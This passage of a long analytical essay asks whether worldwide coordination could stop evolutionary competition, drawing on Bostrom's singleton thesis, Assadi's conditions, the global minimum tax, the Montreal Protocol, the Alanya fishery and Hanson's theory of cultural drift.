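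The agreement changes payoffs, as did the law that barred workshops with less than 10 hours of rest from founding successors. It removes only the reward for setting a rate below 15 percent. Countries can still compete above that minimum, and the company in the example still saves 10 million euros by avoiding the 25 percent country.

Britain, Japan and much of the European Union began applying the rules in 2024. The United States did not adopt them, and members of Congress proposed retaliatory taxes on countries that used them against American companies. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced a compromise called the side-by-side package. According to RSM, an accounting network, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to it. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, groups headquartered in a qualifying country owe no top-up tax to other groups' home countries or to the other countries where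 they operate. Only the United States qualified on the day of the announcement.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the package as mainly a response to American concerns. In return, the countries confirmed that domestic top-up taxes would keep their priority. These taxes still apply to American groups, so a tax haven with a domestic top-up tax can still collect the full 15 percent. According to the OECD statement quoted in TaxProf Blog's *OECD Press Release and Webinar* (2026), this protects the right of every country, and developing countries in particular, to be first to tax income earned there.

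The United States also has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it applies to the average rate across countries. Suppose an American group earns 100 million in a haven, taxed at 5 percent, and 100 million in Germany, taxed at 25 percent. Its average rate is 15 percent, so it may owe nothing more at home. Under the original rules, which apply to each country separately, it would owe another 10 million on its profits in the haven. If the haven now drops its domestic top-up tax, it can again gain by undercutting other countries, but only for American groups, because it cannot offer European ones the same 5 percent rate.

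The package also exempts some tax incentives, as Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* notes. A government that may no longer attract business by cutting its tax rate may be able to attract it with tax credits for factories or research. Such credits at least reward companies for activity in the country, whereas a low rate can attract profits that exist there only on paper. But they are still a way to compete, and governments are likely to use them.

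### Control over ideas and control over births

Ideas spread faster than genes, so control over them can work faster. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about their opponents within a week, whereas the eugenicists would have needed thousands of years to make a rare recessive gene half as common.

Control over ideas is harder to notice than control over births, and people are unlikely to complain about losing ideas they have never seen. Women knew when officials had forced them to have abortions. In the reranking experiment, 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and most Beijing students with free software showed no interest in the news they were missing.

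Ideas are also difficult to control because officials cannot observe beliefs directly, as they can births. They may mistake obedient silence for agreement, and people who recite an approved doctrine may privately alter it. Even if officials succeed, they may suppress the criticism that would have revealed their mistakes. Hanson similarly worries that harmful norms can spread unnoticed once cultures no longer compete.

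This makes control over ideas a more serious threat to free thought than control over births, even though it is usually less violent toward individuals. People forbidden to have a second child can still argue that the law is unjust, but people who never encounter the argument against a law may not think to object. This is one reason rulers use censorship to stay in power. A ranking rule that applies equally to all opinions is less dangerous than a list of banned opinions, especially if the platform publishes the rule and lets users switch it off. But if most users switched it off, the rule would have little effect on which ideas spread.

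Controlling institutions avoids much of this conflict, because a state can forbid a practice and still let people defend it. A finance minister can call the minimum tax a mistake, and voters can elect a party that promises to withdraw from it. The United States objected to the tax and won an exemption for its companies. A small country could hardly have won one just by objecting.

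## How much of the world must take part, and whether it could

The United States won its exemption from the minimum tax because other countries had no way to make it comply. A scheme to control which variants spread would face the same difficulty, and a power that stayed outside it could eventually outgrow the members. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution permanently.

### What counts as a singleton

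He assumes that unguided competition would eliminate eudaemonic agents, and that a power that protects them lowers its output and so loses ground to rivals. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can accept the lower output. It must also keep rivals from arising inside it, because a faction that outgrew the rest could overturn the policy.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a stable alliance of leading powers would all qualify. A superintelligent machine could guarantee security without most inhabitants ever noticing it. A singleton could allow experiments because it could step in if one turned out badly.

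Even a moral code could be a singleton if its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. Suppose people meet at random to trade. Two followers earn 4 each, and two outsiders earn 2 each. A follower who meets an outsider offers poor terms, and each earns 1. Following the code takes effort worth 0.5 per meeting. If x is the share of followers in the population, a follower earns an average of 0.5 + 3x per meeting and an outsider earns 2 − x. Outsiders therefore gain by joining when followers make up more than 37.5 percent of the population, and followers gain by leaving when they make up less.

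The code also has to survive people who only pretend to follow it. When everyone else follows the code, a follower earns 3.5, while a pretender earns 4 if undetected and 1 if the trading partner notices. The code therefore lasts only if followers catch more than one pretender in six.

Such a broad definition makes Bostrom's thesis easier to accept but less informative. If any lasting arrangement that solves the world's coordination problems is a singleton, the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that controlling evolution takes worldwide coordination. It still implies that no country could succeed alone among rivals. That is disputable, because a country that nobody could attack might not need anyone's agreement.

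Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a strong defensive advantage. There is no sharp line between the first two. Assadi is unsure, for instance, whether the United States was one state or many in the 1780s, under its first, looser constitution.

### A government for the whole world

A world government would have a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of force. It could ban a profitable but harmful practice everywhere at once, so that nobody fell behind by giving it up.

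National leaders might create a world government voluntarily by handing powers to international bodies. Hanson has argued that national elites are merging into a single global elite, which could slowly turn into a kind of world government. At present, international bodies mostly rely on rewards they can withhold. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power but refuses that help to those it believes are seeking nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could speed up the move towards world government, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. A new religion or ideology could also speed it up. An observer in 600 AD would have looked to the Persian and Byzantine empires to unite the Middle East and North Africa, and would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

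Conquest would require one power to become much stronger than the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95. The 95 percent figure is generous, because Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15 percent to about 76. To reach 95 percent, the country would have to grow 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world for about 156 years, or 10 points a year faster for about 47.

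Wealth alone might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more influence than its wealth would. On the other hand, the first country to learn to block nuclear missiles might conquer rivals as rich as itself.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, because the largest human groups have grown from bands to city-states, nations and international alliances. Assadi describes the same trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each century, it would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving for 100,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for a million. Even a million years is a tiny part of the time for which Earth can support life. A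 world government might also be a tyranny, and people would have no other country to flee to.

### Bargains between rivals

Independent powers could instead agree to give up practices that all of them would regret. Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's work on war to explain why such bargains fail. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning, the first can expect 50 from a war and the second can expect 30. Both then prefer any peaceful division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 to a war. But suppose both are more optimistic, and the first puts its own chance at 75 percent and the second puts its own at 55. They now expect 65 and 45, which add up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy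 both.

The two states could compare their evidence, but evidence of military strength is often useful to an enemy. For example, the United States would find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without helping someone prevent that retaliation. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of establishing a fact without revealing anything else, might one day help. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders show how determined they are. Assadi warns that technology might help deceivers just as much.

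States that agree on the odds may still be unable to trust each other later. Suppose the second state hands over 60 of the 100, which raises the first state's chance of winning any later war to 90 percent. The first can then expect 80 from fighting for everything, so it can demand at least that much and leave the second with 20 or less. The second would have done better to fight at the start, when it could expect 30. An agreement to limit growth would be similarly fragile, because a power that cheated early might become too strong to punish.

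Deposits are one remedy for this commitment problem. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries signing environmental treaties should put large sums in escrow with a third party and lose the money if they break the agreement. Assadi suggests doing the same for peace treaties. If cheating gains a country 10 billion dollars and inspectors catch cheats half the time, the deposit must exceed 20 billion. Someone also has to keep the money where no member can seize it. Cryptographic escrow services can do this without a bank, although at present they mostly serve criminals, for example in collecting ransoms. But no deposit would deter a power that expected cheating to make it ruler of the world, because it could then take the deposits too.

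### Machines that enforce treaties

Rivals might also build a machine together to enforce their agreement. Assadi takes this idea of "treaty bots" from Bostrom and Shulman. The machine would keep enforcing the treaty even if its makers changed their minds, but each side would first have to be sure that the other had hidden nothing in the design.

The Underhanded C Contest shows how hard that could be. Entrants write code in the programming language C that looks harmless to expert readers but does something malicious. The 2015 contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear danger, was based on an imaginary disarmament treaty. Inspectors would measure an object that a country presented as a warhead, and a program would compare the measurements with those of a trusted example. The program would output only yes or no, to protect secrets about the design.

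The winning program secretly changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object containing very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could use this trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi notes that the trick might have failed in a language that allows formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). But the two sides could still misunderstand what they had specified. Real negotiators might examine a short program for longer than the contest's judges did. A machine that could detect violations and punish a great power would be far more complicated, with many more places to hide something.

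Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly, by showing one another their code and altering themselves so they cannot break a promise. Assadi doubts this is certain enough to rely on. If those AIs resemble much larger versions of today's neural networks, other AIs may be unable to predict from their code how they will behave.

### Wanting less from one another

Rivals will also find it easier to agree if they have less reason to fight. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that prosperity increases what a winner could take but makes people less eager to take it. Suppose a person's well-being is the natural logarithm of their wealth, measured in multiples of what they need to survive, and death counts as zero. A war that offers a 90 percent chance of doubling their wealth and a 10 percent chance of death would then raise their expected well-being only if they started with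 less than 512 times what they need to survive.

| Wealth at the start | Well-being in peace | Expected well-being from war |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times subsistence | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 times subsistence | 6.91 | 6.84 |

Fighting benefits the poor person but not the rich one. But this depends on how quickly people become satisfied, which is a fact about present human psychology. An agent with locust-like values would want the thousandth galaxy as much as the first, so becoming richer would not make it more peaceful.

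People's wider aims might also converge. Many political disputes may be about what works, and better social science could settle some of them. If there are moral truths that anyone can discover by reasoning, future people may agree on them as they agree about physics. Even without such truths, people might reach similar values after enough reflection. Assadi treats these only as possibilities.

### If nobody could be conquered

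A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. A society that was nearly impossible to attack could keep an inefficient way of life whatever its neighbours did, as the Andaman islanders could before ships reached them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, making each group safe from the rest. A society that survived until then could live as it liked, although it might have to postpone much of what it valued.

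Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence, and a defensive advantage can disappear, as the islanders' did when ocean navigation improved. A secure border also would not change selection inside the country. The country would still need taxes or bans to protect its own eudaemonic agents, though it could adopt these measures without fear of invasion.

This is the clearest exception to Bostrom's thesis. He could reply that such a country would still lose the race for unclaimed resources and end up with a shrinking share of the universe. The thesis is therefore much stronger if the goal is to use most of the universe well than if it is to keep some worthwhile life going somewhere.

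### How likely is an unchosen future?

Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if none of the three conditions holds. Its probability then cannot be lower than the probability that all three fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ a × b × c

- a is the probability that there is no world government.
- b is the probability that there is no strong multilateral coordination, given that there is no world government.
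- c is the probability that there is no strong defensive advantage, given that neither of the others exists.

Assadi offers no estimates. With figures chosen only for illustration, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21 percent. These figures apply only if humanity does not first die out or lose power to uncontrolled AIs. If there were a 10 percent chance of either happening first, the lower bound would fall to 0.9 × 0.21, or about 19 percent.

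The formula is most useful for showing how confident an optimist has to be. One could push the bound below 1 percent by giving each condition about a 79 percent chance of holding, even after the earlier ones had failed, or by being 99 percent sure of a single condition, but few people have good grounds for either.

The three figures also affect one another. Assadi points out that weapons that favour attack make world conquest easier. If no world government ever forms, that is some evidence that defence is strong, which should lower c. But the distrust that prevents a world government might also prevent treaties, which should raise b.

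The 21 percent figure is a lower bound only if competition is certain to produce an unchosen future whenever all three conditions fail. If it does so only 80 percent of the time, those cases contribute 0.8 × 0.21, or about 17 percent, and the true figure could be lower than 21 percent. Competition may not always produce an unchosen future, because restraint can survive by winning converts, a valued activity can bring competitive benefits that offset the resources it uses, and competition might happen to produce a future people would have chosen anyway.

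The figure could also be too low, since a world government might exist and do nothing about competition. If a fifth of the remaining 79 percent of cases also led to an evolutionary future, they would add about 16 percentage points, for a total of about 33 percent. Assadi's bound is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as an estimate. It supports the modest conclusion that nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future.

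### Fishing by lottery

Assadi's first example of coordination without a government is the fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made it famous as one of many cases of people managing a shared resource themselves. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, growing numbers of fishers had been crowding the best sites since 1960 and setting nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. They took about 15 years to find a solution.

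Each September, the fishers met in a coffee house, listed the fishing sites and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved one site east every day until January, when the fish turned back and the fishers began moving west instead. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 sites, so on any day a few crews had to rest, mend nets or fish by other methods. The fishers left a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local police, but it was not legally binding. They enforced it themselves, through social pressure and sometimes threats of violence.

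Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, explains why taking turns worked for the fishers of Alanya. Suppose two fishers share a good site that yields 14 and a poor one that yields 6, and split the catch if they choose the same site. Each does better at the good site whatever the other does, so both go there and get 7. If they took turns, each would average 10. A fisher whose turn it is at the poor site could still gain 1 by cheating, but the rightful user of the good site would be there to see it. In Alanya, a cheat who stayed at a good site would also wrong a different neighbour every day. Monitoring took almost no extra effort, because the fishers were at their sites anyway.

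Few of these advantages exist on a larger scale. Kaivanto notes that monitoring large offshore sites takes considerable resources. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, Ostrom found that the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir failed where the fishers were numerous and had different interests. Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* leaves open whether ideas from small, close communities can work on the open ocean. Even Alanya's long-term record is uncertain, since SES Library found too little information to judge how the system fared after the 1980s.

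### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol shows that coordination can include the whole world. In 1985 governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts in pollution. Two years later, the protocol added binding limits on chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The convention now has 198 parties, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes as universal ratification.

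A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic ozone hole in 2025 was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

The treaty set limits and also changed countries' incentives. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and rich members helped poor ones pay for the transition. Industry also found substitutes, so a country that complied gave up little and did not fall steadily behind those that delayed.

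Some cheating still occurred. Scientists measuring the air found unexpected emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, and traced much of them to eastern China. The emissions later fell. IISD, a research institute, reports that governments at a November 2025 meeting argued about gaps between reported and measured emissions of HFCs, greenhouse gases that the treaty now covers, and about regions without monitoring. Similar disputes about digital minds would be much harder to settle. Foreign scientists can measure a banned gas when it drifts across borders, but they would have no such way to detect a banned mind running on a private computer.

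### Rules against cloning

Human cloning is a closer example of controlled reproduction. Assadi observes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on it without a world government to impose them. Their agreement is encouraging but largely untested, because a human clone would take as long to grow up as any other child, and a country that permitted cloning would not become richer or stronger than its neighbours. By contrast, permitting unlimited copying of skilled digital workers might double a country's workforce in days.

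None of these three agreements both covered the whole world and had to withstand a large, lasting reward for cheating. The fishers faced a real temptation to cheat, but there were only about a hundred of them. The ozone treaty covered every country but required a fairly small sacrifice. The minimum tax comes closer to combining global coverage with a strong temptation to cheat, and the strongest economy soon obtained special terms.

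### Cooperation on a planet without rivals

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, argue that worldwide cooperation is hard because human groups became larger and more cooperative largely by competing with other groups. In their account, groups that worked together well in hunting, farming or fighting gained resources and grew, which allowed them to exploit still more. Maine's lobster fishers, for example, seem to have developed close cooperation within their harbour gangs because the gangs competed fiercely for territory.

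Rules that protect the environment tend to appear later, and mostly within groups large enough to control the resource. This would explain why countries often fine polluters at home but rarely manage to fine one another. Selection could improve rules for a whole planet in the same way only if there were many planetwide societies, so that those with better rules could outlast or outgrow the rest, but humanity has "only one patch", as Waring and colleagues put it.

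Institutions on a single planet might in theory keep changing until a set emerged that lasted. Waring and colleagues think this would be far too slow, because selection among smaller groups would work against it. They count roughly 200 nations, which last about 250 years each, and an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. In a thousand years, companies would go through more than 50 generations and nations about four. Selection among companies favours whatever earns money now, even if it harms others.

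Heylighen and Campbell had made a similar argument in 1995. They thought that group loyalty evolved for conflict with outsiders and so works against organising the whole world. A foreign threat unites people, and insecure national leaders can exploit this by exaggerating one. A world government could not unite its citizens this way because there would be no foreigners.

The argument is convincing about unplanned evolution, but people can also plan. Negotiators wrote the Montreal Protocol without other planets to learn from. Waring and colleagues acknowledge this example and accept that their models leave out foresight. They also accept that stopping climate change would take much less cooperation than merging humanity into one society. People can try many rules in one country before extending them to others, but nobody can test on a small scale how a world authority would behave once it had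 no rivals.

They advise using competition to build cooperation. Treaties, carbon taxes and tariffs could make high emissions a disadvantage for countries and companies that now gain from them. This is another way of changing payoffs, and it too requires governments to agree on the rules before selection can help.

### Colonies and strangers

A world government on Earth would stop being a singleton if independent space colonies arose within its reach. Distance would make them hard to control. News of a rebellion 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive, and any force sent in response would take at least another 1,000 years to get there.

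Bostrom's solution is for the colonists' makers to give them a basic desire to obey the law, which would require them to give their successors the same desire. As technology improved, they would have to check each successor more thoroughly, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

That chance would have to fall quickly, because the number of colonies would be growing. Suppose settlers spread outwards at a steady speed and found n² colonies in the nth generation, since new colonies lie on the surface of an expanding sphere. Suppose also that the first colony has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rebelling. If each new colony's risk falls as 1/n², the expected number of rebels stays at 1/1,000 per generation, or one over the first thousand generations. If it falls as 1/n⁴, the expected number over all time is only about 1/600. Both figures assume that colonies rebel independently, but a flaw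 in the original design could make many of them rebel together.

Loyal neighbours might contain a rebel colony in settled space, but a rebel colony at the frontier could race ahead to unclaimed stars. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone wide colonisation until it had the technology to keep its colonies loyal. Waiting would be safe only if nobody else was expanding towards the same stars.

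Civilisations from other planets are the only rivals that an agreement on Earth cannot include in advance. Bostrom's definition allows many singletons in the universe, provided they are too far apart to affect one another. Assadi, crediting the researcher Lukas Finnveden, notes that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet, but does not pursue it. A civilisation that had slowed its growth to protect eudaemonic life might meet one that had not, and the possible outcomes would again be conquest, bargaining and defence. Bargaining would be difficult because the two would share no history and might wait centuries for a reply, but distance could make defence easier.

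A cautious singleton might claim as much territory as it could before it relaxed, in case another civilisation was coming. If civilisations met often, there would be a population of planetwide societies, which Waring and colleagues find missing on Earth. Selection among them would favour those best at taking and holding space, whatever their members had agreed to value.

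## What is lost when competition stops testing cultures

A world authority would end competition between whole societies. Robin Hanson's model of colonists racing between the stars shows how destructive competition can be, but he also argues that competition between whole cultures has almost ended, and that this is a disaster. He calls the problem cultural drift, in which shared norms change but selection no longer keeps them adaptive. A norm is adaptive here if it helps the people who hold it leave successors. If Hanson is right, coordinated control could end what remains of the process that has kept human societies working.

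### How cultures used to be corrected

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson distinguishes practices that people can vary on their own from norms they have to share. A firm can try new software without other firms' agreement. But only Iran lets people sell a kidney, so someone elsewhere who thinks this is a good idea cannot test it. Competition between firms can sort good software from bad, but only competition between countries can test the ban on selling kidneys.

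In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson compares shared norms to the features that define a species and cannot vary much within it. He says that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rainforests, which have many small species, than from large uniform ones. He also says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones.

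Selection keeps shared norms adaptive only if there are many cultures, failure has real consequences, and neither the surroundings nor the norms change too fast. Hanson thinks the world met all these conditions in 1700 and now meets none.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each of about a thousand people | A few at most, dominated by one international elite |
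| Consequences of failure | War, famine and disease ruined weak communities, and neighbours absorbed them | Rich, healthy, peaceful cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in surroundings | The world doubled in size about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Change in norms | Slow, because people tried to live as their parents had | Fast, because activists and youth movements seek change |

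In the Price equation, selection among cultures depends on differences between them. If only one culture is left, the covariance term, which measures this selection, is zero, and norms change only through what people alter as they pass them on.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in each generation one healthy culture in ten adopts a harmful norm and never drops it. If the norm halves the number of successors a culture leaves, about 89 percent of cultures are healthy in the long run, because healthy neighbours keep replacing the others. If it reduces successors by only 20 percent, 56 percent are healthy, and if it reduces them by 10 percent or less, every culture ends up with the norm. A single world culture facing the same risk has a 35 percent chance of staying healthy for ten generations, and it has no neighbours to replace it if it fails.

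But people can also notice that a norm is harmful and give it up. If the single culture has a 30 percent chance of doing so in each generation, it will be healthy three quarters of the time. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on modern societies being bad at correcting themselves.

### The evidence from falling fertility

Hanson came to the theory through falling birth rates. He found about half a dozen cultural trends behind them, including later parenthood and the belief that each child needs a great deal of attention, and wondered why so many trends lowered fertility. He also suspects drift in mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws and high spending on medicine and schooling, but his case for these is much weaker. Fertility is his best example because natural selection works through reproduction, and a population that does not replace itself is failing to reproduce enough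 to last.

Hanson expects the world's population and then its economy to peak and shrink, until innovation almost stops. Small, insular religious groups with high birth rates would then take over. The Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled every 20 years for more than a century. At that rate they would equal today's world population of 8 billion in about 290 years, or match the rest of humanity in about 220 if it shrank by 1 percent a year. Ultra-Orthodox Jews are growing about as fast. Hanson considers both groups honest and helpful to their neighbours, but he expects them to discard open inquiry, which he values most in his own culture. Later they would grow rich, merge into a new world culture and start to drift too.

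His precedent is the early Christians, who by his account doubled in number every 20 years for three centuries and then threw out much of Roman culture. But a large share of early Christians were converts, and the Amish accept very few converts. The date also depends heavily on the growth rate. If the Amish doubled every 40 years, they would take about 570 years to reach 8 billion.

Hanson's interviewer objected that a low-fertility civilisation might sustain itself indefinitely by taking in people who leave strict, fertile communities such as the Amish. Hanson replied that a large, rich culture attracts these people, but once it had shrunk, they would have nothing comparable to join.

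The claim about innovation rests on economic models in which new ideas depend on the number of people working. Suppose technology now raises output per person by 2 percent a year, and this rate falls in proportion to a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year. Growth then fades towards zero, but technology still raises output per person to about 7.4 (e²) times its current level. To conclude that a civilisation would fall, Hanson also has to argue that a shrinking economy can no longer support some kinds of production, and that people forget skills they have stopped using.

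*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay the interviewer wrote afterwards, calls this the weakest part of the argument. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, said his results were not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson, who defended the idea that crowds can copy accurately even when individuals cannot, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend much less on population size. AI could also make up for missing researchers. Hanson accepts that human-level AI would keep innovation going if it were cheap enough, but he doubts it would end drift, because AIs that learned their norms from people could drift along with them.

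### A contest for status

Small families may also result from too much competition of another kind, the contest for prestigious positions that Colleran describes. Boyd and Richerson have compared the result to the peacock's tail, because everyone has to spend more years and money to stand out, which leaves less and less of both for children.

Hanson replies that this happened because the signs of status drifted. A culture that admired the wrong things would once have lost out to its neighbours. The two explanations are compatible, since a contest for status could push birth rates down while weak selection between cultures failed to stop it. But they suggest different remedies. If the contest is the main cause, a country could try to make the prizes matter less, for instance by persuading employers to ask for fewer qualifications, without reviving competition between cultures.

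Hanson's argument fits poorly with the timing of the fall in French birth rates. The fall began in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before the state, by his account, turned separate peasant cultures into one France. A single national or world culture cannot have started that decline, though it may have helped small families to spread.

### Adaptive for whom?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an essay on a talk Hanson gave in 2024, argues that if the Amish replaced everyone else, selection among cultures would be working as it should. It asks why he calls this outcome a problem for humanity. Everything he fears losing, such as technology and liberal government, is something his own culture values.

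Hanson agreed in a reply. He wrote that people who liked Roman culture had reason to prevent its fall, and that people who like modern culture are in the same position. He argued that anything maladaptive eventually disappears, so people who want open inquiry to survive must combine it with habits that keep a society going. He did not claim that whatever is adaptive is good.

Hanson, like Bostrom, wants to save things that selection might remove. Bostrom would change the conditions so that valued ways of life can win, while Hanson would give up some of what his culture values to keep the rest. Neither can treat fitness as the final test of what is worth keeping. For example, few people who object to hitting children would change their minds if they learned that parents who hit their children had more grandchildren.

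### An old fear of bullies

In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson argues that people want to control competition out of a habit from the small bands in which humans once lived. The weaker members of a band joined forces against anyone who might dominate the rest, and the group talked until it agreed what to do. Farming then required obedience, religion and war. Hanson argues that now that people are rich and safe, they have drifted back towards the older attitudes, and educated elites treat the whole world as their band. These elites see companies, nuclear power, genetic engineering and AI much as foragers saw a dangerous bully, and Hanson thinks they have consistently regulated such things too heavily.

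In *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson notes that many countries restrict the same technologies. If nations compete, one country's refusal to use a technology should make others keener to adopt it, so Hanson takes the shared restrictions as a sign that these countries' elites belong to a single culture.

To test the theory, Hanson asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify each as a move towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes the models could classify, 37 percent were towards forager ways between 1400 and 1726, 59 percent in the next century, 65 percent in the century after that, and 89 percent in the last hundred years. This is weak evidence, because the same models chose and scored the changes, and the forager category is very broad. It includes travel, leisure, democracy, promiscuity and a decline in religion, and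 rich people might choose most of these for reasons unrelated to ancient forager bands.

Even if the theory is true, it does not show that the fear is mistaken. The foragers' alliances restrained real bullies, and an inherited fear of snakes is useful where snakes are venomous. Bostrom's argument about unconscious competitors has to be judged on its own premises.

### Markets for norms

Hanson's favourite remedy is futarchy, a form of government he invented in which voters choose goals and betting markets determine policies. Suppose the goal is for a million people to live in space as soon as possible, and someone proposes a school reform. In one market, traders bet on when the goal will be reached if the government adopts the reform, and in another they bet on when it will be reached if the government does not. If the prices imply 2240 with the reform and 2260 without it, the government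 adopts the reform, and everyone who bet on the date without it gets that money back.

The goal must be something a collapsing civilisation could not reach. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* Hanson suggests giving it a weight of about 30 percent and dividing the rest among ordinary aims such as peace, income and leisure. He hopes that citizens would come to see a goal like settling space as sacred and be too ashamed to abandon it when it required sacrifices. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) reports that several organisations, mostly in cryptocurrency, are testing futarchy.

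Hanson admits that nobody knows how to steer a culture, and he wants companies to practise first. He says that firms stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for less than 20 years on average. According to him, they fall mostly because their cultures go bad, and two thirds of their attempts to fix those cultures fail. A reader pointed out that firms at the top have usually been lucky, so many would slip back even if their cultures stayed the same.

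*Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* describes two alternatives. Small groups could aim for their own long-term survival, using markets to estimate how well each group will be doing in a few centuries and tying leaders' pay to those estimates. Or societies could let businesses run much more of life. Investors might own and govern towns, and parents might receive a sellable share of the taxes their children later pay. In the interview, Hanson went further, saying that for-profit orphanages would produce plenty of children if the law let them sell the children at eighteen. He knows that most people hate the idea and that laws against slavery forbid it, but he thinks it should be included among the options.

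Adopting any of these remedies means choosing a selection criterion. Under futarchy, a norm spreads if traders expect it to bring forward the date that voters picked. In a town run for profit, a norm spreads if it makes money for the owners. A group that aims at its own survival adopts the goal that competition would have rewarded anyway. Hanson would leave the choice of variants to markets, but somebody must still decide what the markets reward. The orphanage shows how badly a simple criterion could go wrong.

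Hanson's remedies also need some of the coordination he distrusts. To change the world's prospects, a futarchy would have to govern a large part of it and push people towards norms they had not chosen. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson concedes that a more capable government might make cultural drift worse. Weak governments may have allowed the competition that kept cultures adaptive, and a strong government with the wrong goal could move its society in the wrong direction much faster.

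### Rules that know more than their followers

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), based a similar distrust of planning on the limits of human knowledge. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users all over the world use less of it, though few of them know about the mine. No planner could collect all the facts that such prices reflect. Hayek thought moral traditions also let people benefit from knowledge they do not have. In his view, rules about property, contracts and honest trade spread because groups that followed them grew and prospered, even though hardly anyone understood why the rules worked.

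He therefore wanted reformers to bear the burden of proof. He wrote that he always had to smile when books on evolution ended by urging people to use reason to direct future evolution. In his view, competition is a way to discover things nobody knew beforehand, so nobody can choose its results in advance.

The traditional way of preparing maize is an example of knowledge hidden in a custom. Cooks in Mexico and Central America traditionally soak maize in limewater, which makes one of its vitamins available to the body. Europeans adopted maize without the soaking, and many poor people who ate little else developed pellagra, a disease that can kill. A reformer who abolished the soaking as a waste of time would have caused the same harm.

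But long survival does not prove that a custom contains such knowledge. Many societies practised blood-letting for centuries because the idea was easy to believe and remember. *The Evolution of the Market*, a libertarian essay on Hayek, accepts that success at replicating is not reason enough to leave something alone. Hayek said that evolved rules do not always help the groups that follow them, partly because rulers have often interfered. According to a review in the magazine Regulation (2018), he also saw no reason to expect practices selected this way to make people happy.

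Hayek also argued, less convincingly, that it is contradictory for reason, which evolution produced, to direct future evolution. Evolution also produced the mind of Huxley's gardener, yet he can direct the evolution of cabbages by breeding them. The argument from ignorance is stronger, but its force depends on the kind of control. It is a strong objection to an office that picks every custom, but a weak one to a ban on one practice with known victims. Ignorance does not rule out all control, since Muir bred peaceful hens without knowing which genes mattered.

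Hanson's theory also limits which norms Hayek's applies to. If selection among cultures has been weak for a century, norms from that century contain little tested knowledge and deserve little deference. Older norms were tested in a world of poor villages, so they may not suit present conditions.

### Europe without an emperor

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that modern economic growth began in Europe partly because no empire reunited the continent after Rome fell. Rival rulers had to bargain with merchants for money, copy one another's improvements, and accept that talented or troublesome subjects could move to a neighboring state. The king of Portugal turned Columbus down, but the Spanish monarchs paid for the voyage. When the Chinese court ended its ocean expeditions in the fifteenth century, China had no rival court that could continue them.

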